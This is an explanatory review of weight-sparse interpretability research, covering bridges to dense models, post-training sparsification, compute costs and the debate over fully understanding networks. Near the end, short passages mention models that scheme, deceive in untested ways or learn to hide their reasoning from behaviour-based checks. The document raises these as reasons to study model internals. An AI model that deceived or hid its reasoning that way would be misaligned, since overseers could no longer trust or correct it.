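The edits show that a channel from a readable circuit can correspond to a direction that the dense model uses. The bridges' training did not include these edits, and changing a direction unrelated to quotes would be unlikely to make a single quote much more probable.

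A dense model that closes strings correctly must represent the quote type somewhere. The decoder learns to predict the dense model's activations from the sparse channels, so if one channel tracks the quote type, that channel's decoder row will tend to point along the dense direction that varies with quote type. A researcher could find a similar direction without a sparse model by subtracting the dense model's average activations on double-quoted strings from its average on single-quoted ones. Gao and colleagues report no comparison with this simpler method, so it's unclear how much the sparse model adds to the editing itself.

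The edits also give little evidence about how the dense model computes its answer. In the sparse circuit for closing strings, one attention head uses one channel to find the opening quote and copies the quote's type from another. A dense model could instead use two heads, one for double quotes and one for single quotes, each raising the score of its own closing token. In both cases, the quote type would be present before the layer and the correct answer after it, so an edit to the quote type would work in either model.

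Bridges constrain the mechanism to some extent because they tie the two models together before every layer. If the match were perfect, each sparse layer would compute the same function as the corresponding dense layer on the training text, so a sparse model that solved a task in two steps could not substitute for a dense one that needed five. The two models could still differ inside a layer or on unusual text. Any dense activation that the encoder drops would also be missing from an explanation based on the sparse model, even if the dense model used it.

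Another problem is that Gao and colleagues picked the nodes from pruned circuits. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori found nodes that meant one thing in the pruned model and something else in the original. Gao and colleagues are less likely to have misread their nodes this way, because they looked at both channels' activations on general training text as well as on the task. But they tested only two channels, both chosen because they looked meaningful, so the experiments can't show how often a typical channel has a usable counterpart in the dense model.

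Gao and colleagues also suggest using bridged models to study interference weights, which are connections in a dense model that arise only because its features overlap. One way to look for them would be to convert two sparse channels into directions in the dense model and measure how strongly a dense layer connects those directions. A strong connection with no counterpart in the sparse model's weights would be a candidate for interference. Gao and colleagues report no such experiments.

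### Comparing the models without bridges

Gao and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.93 between the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens as evidence that the two work in similar ways. One model's losses therefore account for about 86% (0.93 squared) of the variation in the other's, compared with 88% for two dense models trained from different random weights.

Much of this agreement probably comes from the text rather than the models. The name of a new variable is hard for any model to predict, and the closing bracket of a short call is easy, whatever mechanism the model uses. The small gap between 86% and 88% is more informative, because it shows that sparse training changes the pattern of errors only slightly more than a new random start does. But two dense models with different starting weights may also use different mechanisms. Sparse and dense models also both fail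 on long nested lists, which is a more specific similarity, but it too concerns what the models predict and not how they predict it.

A more direct approach is to extract circuits from both models and compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs written for the proof checker Lean. They used Gao and colleagues' top-k training method and layer sizes. Their models ranged from dense to 90% zero weights, and they compared the dense model's circuits with those of the model with 75% zero weights.

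The connections in the two models' circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than randomly chosen connections would. The attention heads overlapped much more when a fixed rule chose the ten highest-scoring heads, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equal scores at random. A fixed rule that always breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered head, for example, can pick the same heads in both models even if the scores give no reason to prefer them.

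Low overlap also doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Attention heads in a layer are interchangeable, so head 12 in one model could play the same role as head 80 in another, and a comparison by number would miss the match. Bridges avoid this problem for residual channels because they learn which channels correspond, but they don't match individual heads or neurons. The comparison is also a fairly mild test of sparsity, since a quarter of the sparse model's weights were nonzero, far more than in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

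### Other work on bridges

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested bridges beyond the two original experiments. Drori's code can train bridges, but *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports no results for them.

The only trained bridges from outside OpenAI appear to be the ones asher577 released on an undated page, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They connect Drori's dense model of simple English stories, which has 128 residual channels, to a sparse model with 1,024 channels and 1 in 64 weights nonzero. Both models have two pairs of layers, and training used 3 billion tokens. The page includes no measurements of how well the bridges work.

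The bridges could do some of the computation themselves, because together they can have more weights than the sparse model has nonzero weights. If one model has 128 channels and the other has 1,024, the encoder and decoder between them have 131,072 weights each. With one bridge before each of the four layers, the total is about a million, if none of the maps are sparse. A sparse model of this size has about half a million nonzero weights.

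asher577 also set the encoder to keep a quarter of its outputs, or 256 of 1,024. A vector of 128 numbers can fit into 256 active channels without any loss, for example by giving each dense channel its own sparse channel. So the limit on activations doesn't force the encoder to separate the dense model's features. Any pressure to do so has to come from the sparse weights, which leave the sparse model too few connections to compute with features spread over many channels.

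Training a second model for each dense model also requires substantial additional computation. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* against methods that train sparse models or learn extra sparse representations, and add that these methods may not match the original model closely. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by training a bridged model only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception.

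Testing bridges on a dense layer whose features are known would help show whether they find real features. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP layer to imitate a sparse one, so they know which features the dense copy should contain, up to the copy's 8% error. Someone could train a bridged sparse model on a transformer that uses this copy and check whether its channels match the neurons of the original sparse layer. If they didn't, but the hybrid passes still predicted text well, low KL divergence would be poor evidence that a bridge had found the dense model's real features.

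## Making a trained dense model sparse afterwards

A bridge leaves the dense model unchanged and trains a sparse model beside it. Researchers have also tried to make the dense model itself sparse after training. This would avoid the heavy compute requirements of weight-sparse training, which Gao and colleagues think make it unlikely ever to produce a frontier model directly. Attempts so far remove most of the attention connections between tokens, rewrite weight matrices as products of sparser ones, or delete weights. They differ in how much they harm the model's predictions and in whether they make its circuits easier to read.

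### Closing attention connections

In an ordinary attention head, the softmax gives every available token a positive attention weight, so a head that needs only one token still attends slightly to all the others. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, added gates that can set an attention weight to exactly zero. For each head and each pair of tokens, a gate opens at random with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ is the sigmoid function. The gates use the queries and keys the model already computes, so the trained weights fit the new design unchanged.

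Suppose a query's dot products with the keys of three tokens are 3, −3 and −3. GPT-2 divides these by 8 before the softmax, which gives shares of 0.51, 0.24 and 0.24, so about half of what the head collects comes from tokens that match the query poorly. The three gates open with probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. Usually only the first is open, and the head takes 0.51 of the first token's value and nothing from the others.

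Training then tries to close as many gates as possible without letting the pretraining loss L rise above a limit τ:

minimize Σ_l E|A_l| subject to L ≤ τ,

where E|A_l| is the expected number of open gates in layer l. In practice, Draye and colleagues minimize Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(L − τ) and adjust λ as they go. When the loss is above the limit, λ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below it, λ falls and training closes more gates. Top-k selection fixes the sparsity and accepts whatever loss results, whereas this method does the reverse.

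Draye and colleagues continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. An attention edge here is a connection that one head makes between one pair of tokens.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention edges still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

They describe this as retaining the original loss, but they set the loss limits slightly above the original. The higher loss lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. OLMo's results on a set of standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the original model. The extra training took about 14 days for each model, on one H100 processor for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo.

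GPT-2's texts had 64 tokens, in which a head can connect 2,080 pairs, so the 0.22% of attention that remains is fewer than five pairs. OLMo's texts had 512 tokens, and the remaining 0.44% is about one pair per token. These texts are short, and Draye and colleagues say that tasks requiring dense or long-range attention still need testing.

To find circuits, they scored each attention head by activation patching, then added heads, highest-scoring first, until these accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that involves copying a letter, GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads before the extra training and 9 after it. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. A similar search over attention edges gave circuits with 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

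Some of the reduction in circuit edges is automatic, because the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open edges than the original on any text, and the sparse OLMo about 230 times fewer. The sparse models' circuits therefore contain a larger share of the open edges. The number of heads in each model did not change, so the smaller number of heads in the circuits is better evidence that the circuits became simpler.

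These results come from scores for one prompt at a time. When Draye and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompts, the sparse models still mostly had smaller circuits. The exception was a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt, where the sparse model needed more heads than the original. Draye and colleagues suspect that it uses different circuits for different versions of the task. If so, the model lacks the kind of circuit Gao and colleagues look for, a small one that explains the whole task, even though it has a small circuit for each prompt.

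The gates also help with the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which don't fully explain where attention heads attend. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and measured which heads carry the influence of one feature on another. The sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to account for 90% of that influence. For the prompt `The opposite of "large" is`, five heads in the sparse version carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", while the original needed more than forty. Computing the graph for a prompt took minutes instead of hours because closed gates contribute nothing. The graphs still depend on the transcoders, which can misrepresent what the MLP layers do.

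This method makes only attention sparse. The weights stay dense, so the neurons are probably about as polysemantic as before, and a head that connects two tokens may still carry several kinds of information between them.

### Rewriting weight matrices

Yan and colleagues keep the model's predictions almost the same and rewrite its weights. Their method, sparse weight decomposition, replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparser matrices, W ≈ AB. Between A and B there is a row of new intermediate values, which they call bottleneck units. Unit i reads the input h through column i of A, which gives a single number z_i = h · A_i. It then adds z_i times row i of B to the output, so that

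hAB = Σ_i z_i B_i.

If three neurons all add the same pattern to four residual channels, W uses 12 nonzero weights to do this. One bottleneck unit can do it with 7 weights, three to read the neurons and four to write to the channels. The unit also gives researchers one activation to freeze or edit instead of three.

Yan and colleagues choose A and B with an algorithm from model compression that improves each matrix in turn while holding the other fixed. It minimizes the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over activations h recorded from the model, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Using recorded activations concentrates the errors in directions that the model rarely uses. They also tried a version that needs no text and makes AB as close as possible to W. With the limit set to a quarter of the number of entries in W, this version matched W more closely but damaged the predictions more.

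Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders and with VPD, which splits a matrix into components and trains a second network to choose the ones that matter for each input. In each model, from GPT-2 up to Qwen3.5-27B, every method replaced the same MLP matrix. They generally compared circuits only when the losses before pruning differed by at most 0.001 nats. In GPT-2, the factored matrix was fitted on 16,384 tokens and raised the loss by 0.0009 nats. The transcoders used about 2 million tokens to get similar results. They note that token counts don't measure total computation.

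To extract a circuit, they rank the units by an estimate of how much each one contributes to the right answer and keep the top-ranked ones. They use mean ablation to test on new prompts whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary. On all four tasks in GPT-2, their circuits needed substantially fewer edges than the alternatives to reach the same results in both tests, and the same was true in the larger models. Because the ranking scores each unit separately, it is less likely to produce the accidental circuits that Drori found with learned masks. However, these circuits cover only one matrix, and the rest of the model runs normally.

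The matrices are also much less sparse than those in weight-sparse training. The GPT-2 matrix W connects 3,072 neurons to 768 residual channels, and in the main setting A and B together have half as many nonzero entries as W. Under the settings Yan and colleagues list, an average unit reads from about 1,340 neurons and writes to 192 channels. One unit therefore has more than 1,500 edges, compared with nine in the whole string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues.

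The comparison of edge counts has the same weakness as the one for attention. A transcoder feature with dense weights has 3,840 edges, so a circuit from the factored matrix would have 2.5 times fewer edges even if both circuits had the same number of units. Yan and colleagues also factored the GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense matrices. Those circuits had more edges than the sparse ones, but each dense unit has all 3,840. The sparse circuits also generally had fewer units than the transcoder circuits, which is more informative, but the factored matrix has only 768 units to choose from, while the transcoders had at least 3,072.

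There is some evidence that the units have meanings. Yan and colleagues looked at six high-ranking units from a circuit for the task about years, and the text that activated them suggested that four respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also found that freezing a single unit that helps form one head's queries moved most of the head's attention to the first token of a prompt, changing one share by 0.775. However, they warn that a different budget, starting point or sample of text can produce different units. Neurons in a weight-sparse model don't have this problem, since they are part of the model itself.

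### Deleting weights from an image classifier

The simplest way to make a trained model sparse is to delete its least important weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang did this to DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, and checked the main results on a second model. Most of the experiments used Wanda (Sun et al., 2024), which scores each weight by its magnitude times the typical size of the activation it multiplies. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the model a little more to recover some of its accuracy. For comparison, Zhang gave the dense model the same extra training without removing any weights.

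Zhang compared the models at five levels.

| Level | Measure | Dense | Dense, extra training | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How far they divide into separate modules | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | How well each one separates a class from the rest | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Autoencoder features | The same | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Circuits for one class | Share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
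| Maps of the important parts of an image | Advantage over random maps | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The weights became much more modular, but nothing else became simpler than in the original model. The circuits were slightly larger, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points across the pruned models, and only about a third of the 100 classes had smaller circuits. Accuracy also fell sharply, from 83.7% of images classified correctly in the original model to about 62% with 90% of the weights removed, even after the extra training.

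The neurons separated classes less well after pruning, but most of that drop also appeared in the comparison model, a dense model given extra training. Relative to that model, the pruned neurons separated classes slightly better in DeiT-III and slightly worse in the second model, so pruning had no consistent effect.

Counting weights instead of nodes would have led to the opposite conclusion about circuits. A typical circuit in the dense model contains 22.8% of the weights. After pruning removes 90% of the weights, a typical circuit contains 24.9% of those that remain, or about 2.5% of the original number. The circuit has about one-ninth as many weights as before, but only because pruning removed weights everywhere. The same caution applies to the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues report, although Drori mostly found smaller circuits in sparse models even when counting nodes.

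Zhang also checked that the circuits were real, which is important given Drori's results. After removing 70% of the weights with no extra training, Zhang restored only the deleted weights in one class's circuit in the dense model. This undid 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or from random nodes, undid at most 42%. For example, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the alligator circuit. The dense circuits therefore contain weights that each class depends on, though Zhang did not run this test on circuits from the sparse models.

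### Why sparsity after training may differ

According to Zhang, training can organize a model's computation around sparse weights, while pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. In the earlier example of a concept spread over ten residual channels, deleting 90% of its eighty weights leaves about eight, scattered over several channels, and the concept becomes less accurate without becoming more concentrated. Putting the concept on one channel also takes eight weights, but most of them would have to change together, and a method that scores weights one at a time can't coordinate those changes.

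Another difference is that pruning removes connections without adding neurons or channels, so a pruned model lacks the extra room that Gao and colleagues give their models by widening them.

However, the line between sparsity during and after training is not sharp, since Gao and colleagues also start with a dense model. The more important difference may be how much the model can still change once the pressure to be sparse begins. Gao and colleagues' models still have billions of tokens to learn from at that point, and deleted connections can return. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 for another 1.2 million steps under such pressure, and its circuits then used fewer attention heads. They leave open whether training with sparse attention from the start would lead to different circuits.

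Yan and colleagues choose new units in which the model's existing computation looks sparser, so they don't need to reorganize the model. How far this can go depends on whether a dense model has a sparse description. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic looked for one in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and predictions, with about 331 million implied weights. Some of these weights are interference. For example, the largest weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

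In a random sample, 47.6% of the implied weights improved the model's predictions on average. Deleting the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the model's parameter count, so removing interference was not enough to reveal a small set of readable connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units might reveal one.

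Zhang suggests training the same architecture with sparse weights from scratch and comparing it with the pruned version. Yan and colleagues have come closest to this with GPT-2. They factored all 48 of its attention and MLP matrices, leaving about a third as many nonzero entries. The errors added up across the layers, and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the values of the nonzero entries, without moving them, lowered it to 3.44. They also trained a model of the same dimensions with sparse weights from the start, using the same number of nonzero weights in those matrices. It reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, while factoring and adjusting GPT-2 took 21 million, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

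The two models needed roughly similar numbers of edges on two of the four tasks. On the other two, on indirect objects and Python function documentation, freezing the sparse-trained model's circuits did almost no harm or even helped, so the model did not depend on them. One possible reason is that Yan and colleagues allowed only MLP neurons into those circuits, whereas the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 consists of attention heads. The sparse-trained model also differed from those of Gao and colleagues in ways that probably made its circuits larger. About one weight in three was nonzero, it had no limit on activations and no extra width, and Yan and colleagues evaluated it a little over halfway through its planned training.

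## What sparse training costs, and what the models could be used for

Training with sparse weights from the start seems to give clearer circuits than deleting weights afterwards, but Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as a dense model of comparable capability. They expect that models whose nonzero weights can sit anywhere in a matrix will never approach the efficiency of dense ones. They therefore rule out training a frontier model this way, or fully interpreting an existing one, and propose more modest uses.

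### Why a GPU can't easily skip the zeros

A model that keeps 1 weight in 256 needs only 1/256 of the multiplications of a dense model the same size. The training code does all of them anyway, because on a GPU this is usually faster than picking out the nonzero weights. Training therefore takes about 256 times as much compute as it would for a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't break down their estimate, but this factor alone falls well inside their range. Extra width makes the sparse model somewhat better than that dense model, so the compute gap between equally capable models is a little smaller.

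An H100, a common GPU for training language models, has two main kinds of arithmetic unit. Its Tensor Cores multiply blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations per second in half precision, while its general-purpose units, mostly CUDA cores, reach about 60 trillion. To use the Tensor Cores, the GPU copies a contiguous rectangular tile of each matrix from its main memory to faster memory on the chip, multiplies blocks of up to 128 by 256 entries, and writes the results back. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size has about 33 nonzero weights among its 32,768 entries, so nearly all of the GPU's work is moving zeros and multiplying by them.

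CUDA cores don't need solid tiles, so they can process only the nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues found that they are faster than Tensor Cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. CUDA cores are about 16 times slower, which alone would put the threshold at about 6%. The measured threshold is probably lower because the GPU also has to look up where each weight belongs. Even with no lookup time, a sparse model on CUDA cores would take about 16 times as long as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights on Tensor Cores.

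A chip designed for sparse models wouldn't remove the gap either. It would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models of this kind cannot match dense ones in the efficiency of their basic operations.

Tensor Cores do have a special mode for matrices in which at least two of every four consecutive entries are zero. This mode can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues generally got less. Very sparse matrices fit the pattern almost automatically. If 1 weight in 256 is nonzero and the positions are random, a matrix with 16.8 million entries would have only about one group of four with more than two nonzero entries. But the hardware would still treat half the entries as nonzero, so the mode is more useful for models with between 1% and 50%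 of their weights nonzero.

### The extra costs of training

Better multiplication code could speed up sparse training only to a limited extent. For each weight matrix, a training step passes the activations forward, passes the error signals backward, and computes the gradient of the weights. Sparse weights could make the forward and backward multiplications much faster, but the gradient is the product of two dense matrices, the activations and the error signals. If the three operations take equal time, a step could become at most three times as fast, even if the forward and backward multiplications took no time.

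Selecting which weights to keep requires the whole gradient, so Gao and colleagues suggest estimating its largest entries or spreading the selection over many steps. AdamW's moments are dense too, and discarding the small ones made training worse, so they consider other optimizers. Plain gradient descent and signSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, need no moments, and Adafactor stores them in compressed form. They might also accept worse training if discarding the small moments saved enough compute.

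Annealing would also add a lot of computation. When the number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, the average density over the whole run is about 25%. Ideal sparse code would then do about 65 times as much work as for a model that kept 1 weight in 256 throughout. Gao and colleagues reached a similar loss with faster schedules in their tests, so this extra computation may be avoidable.

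Finding the largest weights and activations takes a surprising amount of time. The standard PyTorch routine sorts the numbers, which is slow. Gao and colleagues got large speedups by guessing a cutoff, counting how many values exceed it, and adjusting the guess until the count is right. An approximate method would be faster still, and the models seem to tolerate one if the last few steps are exact. In an early experiment, though, one such method divided the matrix into groups that lined up with its rows, which gave the sparse weights an unintended structure and made training worse.

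Dead neurons waste some of the remaining compute because the program still processes their rows and columns. Gao and colleagues are also interested in saving compute by combining sparse weights with the mixture-of-experts design, which they think might let a model have more nonzero weights without mixing unrelated computations.

They did not use most of this faster code in their experiments, because it would have required restructuring their software in ways that made it harder to try new ideas. They think these problems can be solved, but that drastically larger models are unlikely unless they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the compute required and the difficulty of going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as open problems.

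### Faster code for sparse activations

Engineers have made more progress with sparse activations. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, describe GPU code for the feedforward (MLP) layers of dense-weight models. They start from the same problem that Gao and colleagues met, that standard sparse routines often run slower than dense ones.

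Modern feedforward layers usually compute

y = (xW_u ⊙ σ(xW_g)) W_d,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and σ is a nonlinear function. The factor σ(xW_g), called the gate, decides how much of each neuron's signal gets through. If σ is ReLU, many gates are exactly zero, and the layer doesn't need the rest of the computation for those neurons.

1. The GPU multiplies the input by W_g on its Tensor Cores, zeros and all.
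2. Before it writes the result to main memory, it packs the nonzero gates together with their positions. Cetin and colleagues designed a new storage format for this, which packs the entries of each tile separately so that the GPU can do it as part of the multiplication.
3. For each active neuron only, it loads one column of W_u and one row of W_d and finishes the computation.

A mild penalty on activations during training makes more than 99% of them zero. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, each token activated on average fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer. Cetin and colleagues compared such models with ordinary dense ones of the same size.

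| Weights | Change in speed, running the model | Change in speed, training | Average score on seven tasks, dense | Average score, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −1.5% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | +7.1% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | +11.6% | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | +21.9% | 49.1% | 48.8% |

The largest model also needed less memory per token, so it could use bigger batches, which contributed to its gain in training speed.

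These gains are small for layers that are 99% inactive because much of the work stays dense. Cetin and colleagues say that feedforward layers take over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models. Skipping nearly all the arithmetic in W_u and W_d would save about two-thirds of that, or 53% of the total, so the model could run about 2.1 times as fast at best. The actual speedup was 1.2 times, because the sparse part runs on CUDA cores, which are slow.

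The speedups can be larger when a model generates text one token at a time. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports feedforward layers that run 2.06 times as fast on a GPU with 90% of activations at zero, and 3.31 times as fast with a gate that has fewer parameters. When the GPU processes many tokens at once, it has to load more of the weight matrix, because it needs the weights of every neuron that is active on any of them.

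### Whether the faster code would help weight-sparse models

Part of this work could carry over. Multiplying a few active neurons by a dense weight matrix is the same kind of operation as multiplying a sparse weight matrix by dense activations, so similar code could handle both. Weights should be easier to pack than activations, because they stay the same from token to token once training is over.

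Both kinds of model can have more than 99% zeros, so the degree of sparsity is not the obstacle. But an inactive neuron also makes its weight gradients zero, so Cetin and colleagues avoid the dense gradient computation that remains a bottleneck for weight-sparse training. Their models also lose almost no capability, so any saving is a net gain over a dense model of the same size. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of comparable capability, and even a threefold speedup would leave it at 33 to 333 times. Cetin and colleagues did not test weight-sparse models.

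### A fully interpreted model of moderate size

Gao and colleagues said in announcing the paper that they mainly hope to scale the method up to a fully interpretable model of moderate size. They suggest that understanding a model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. They would work up to it through a series of increasingly capable models, which they call model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals.

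This assumes that what researchers find in sparse models also occurs in dense ones. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers learn the same recurring circuit patterns, or motifs, at every scale, whether or not their weights are sparse. If so, researchers could learn from sparse models which motifs to look for in frontier models. The evidence so far is thin because it concerns which predictions the two kinds of model get wrong, not the circuits that produce those predictions.

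GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 12,000 times the highest nonzero count of any model on the chart of capability and circuit size. Newer models match GPT-3 with far fewer weights, but they still have billions. GPT-1, from 2018, would be a more realistic next step, since its roughly 117 million weights are about eight times that highest nonzero count.

### A bridged model for one kind of behaviour

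Another proposal is to explain only a small part of a frontier model. Researchers would train a sparse model and bridges on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The sparse model would have much less to learn, so it could be smaller and need less compute to train. Gao and colleagues say the result might be too limited to fully reverse-engineer a model's behaviour but useful in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

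So far, the bridges have shown only that editing two hand-picked channels can change a dense model's predictions, and a safety case would need more than that. A sparse model trained on known examples of deception would show how the dense model deceives in similar cases, but the dense model might also deceive in ways those examples never trigger. Some of Drori's circuits had a similar weakness, because the pruning prompts never exposed a wrong rule.

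### A simpler language for automated interpretation

Language models can already write explanations of other models' parts, and Gao and colleagues suspect that this work is limited mainly by a lack of good parts to explain. A circuit with only a few nodes and edges would be simpler for an automated system to describe. The researchers expect to need such a system anyway, because the circuits for complex behaviour in a capable model would be too large for people to read.

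In an early test, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* used language models to look for rules that explain single weights. They found reliable rules for a much larger share of the weights in sparse models than in dense ones, but left most weights unexplained in both.

### The case for full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to try to understand a whole network. Some pursue this ambitious goal, while others take a pragmatic approach and use whatever works to answer a particular safety question. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, explains why many moved away from the ambitious goal around 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious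 text, or to text with no clear connection. When researchers tried to use these maps for practical work such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

Leo Gao, the first author of the sparse-weights paper, later defended the ambitious goal, speaking for himself. He argues that understanding a model's mechanism helps most when its behaviour fits more than one explanation, for example when it might be scheming (pretending to share its developers' goals). He compares testing behaviour to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects future systems to be very different from current ones, and argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give some warning before it fails, if its developers know why it works.

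Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. Wang and colleagues' 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and did not explain the MLP layers. The sparse circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours he considers roughly as complex. He admits the comparison is awkward because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time.

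He concedes that sparse training can't itself reach frontier models, and that neurons and connections chosen at random from the whole model are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. He argues for the method because it makes few assumptions about what researchers will find. He thinks they would learn from an interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2, using more efficient methods that exploit whatever structure they had discovered.

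One critic replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because a model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Gao might mean only that a person could answer any particular question, given enough time. But a reliable answer would still require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is hard in practice because, in dense models, other components sometimes take over the work of one that researchers remove, and some attention heads reduce support for the answer that the rest of the model promotes. The critic added that if the goal is only a well-supported answer, it is unclear why anyone should call it ambitious.

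The same critic, though, likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to be part of the field, partly because their results are more likely to apply to future models. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that an approach is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort with help from AI. A third pointed out that methods based on behaviour could fail completely if a model learned to hide its reasoning. That is a reason to look inside models, though it doesn't show that a complete account is possible.

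### Whether complex behaviour has a small circuit

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, asked in a comment on the announcement how the method would scale to circuits such as "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions". Those circuits presumably involve far more than the two neurons and two attention channels that close a string.

Gao and colleagues accept the premise. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect extremely large and complicated circuits, because their explanations go down to single neurons and channels. On pessimistic assumptions, capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". No method would then find a small circuit, which they say would limit the promise of ambitious interpretability as a whole.

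Automated interpretation might help with a large circuit made of understandable parts, much as programmers manage software with millions of lines, but it would not help if the parts made sense only in combination. The existing circuits are weak evidence about which is true of complex behaviour. The bracket circuit had 59 more components before Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand, and its task was only to choose between one closing bracket and two.

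### The claim that dense networks are already clean

The case for sparse weights starts from the observation that individual neurons in dense models are hard to understand. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged that observation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote the 2020 study of polysemantic neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, argues that the field misread its classic evidence, including his own. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

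The best-known example is the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. He thinks the last layer of InceptionV1 is confusing because of the model's architecture and weak tools. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

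Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and comes to respond to related ones. One language-model neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead put unrelated things on the same neuron. If Cammarata is right, a person can work out why a neuron's meanings belong together without first training a second model to separate them.

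His main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each side a pole. According to IBTimes UK, he estimates that nearly 90% of poles mainly do one job and about 7% do two connected ones, which leaves 2% to 4% that he can't yet explain.

He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference. But the two figures don't measure the same thing, because the tools and the standard for a successful interpretation both changed.

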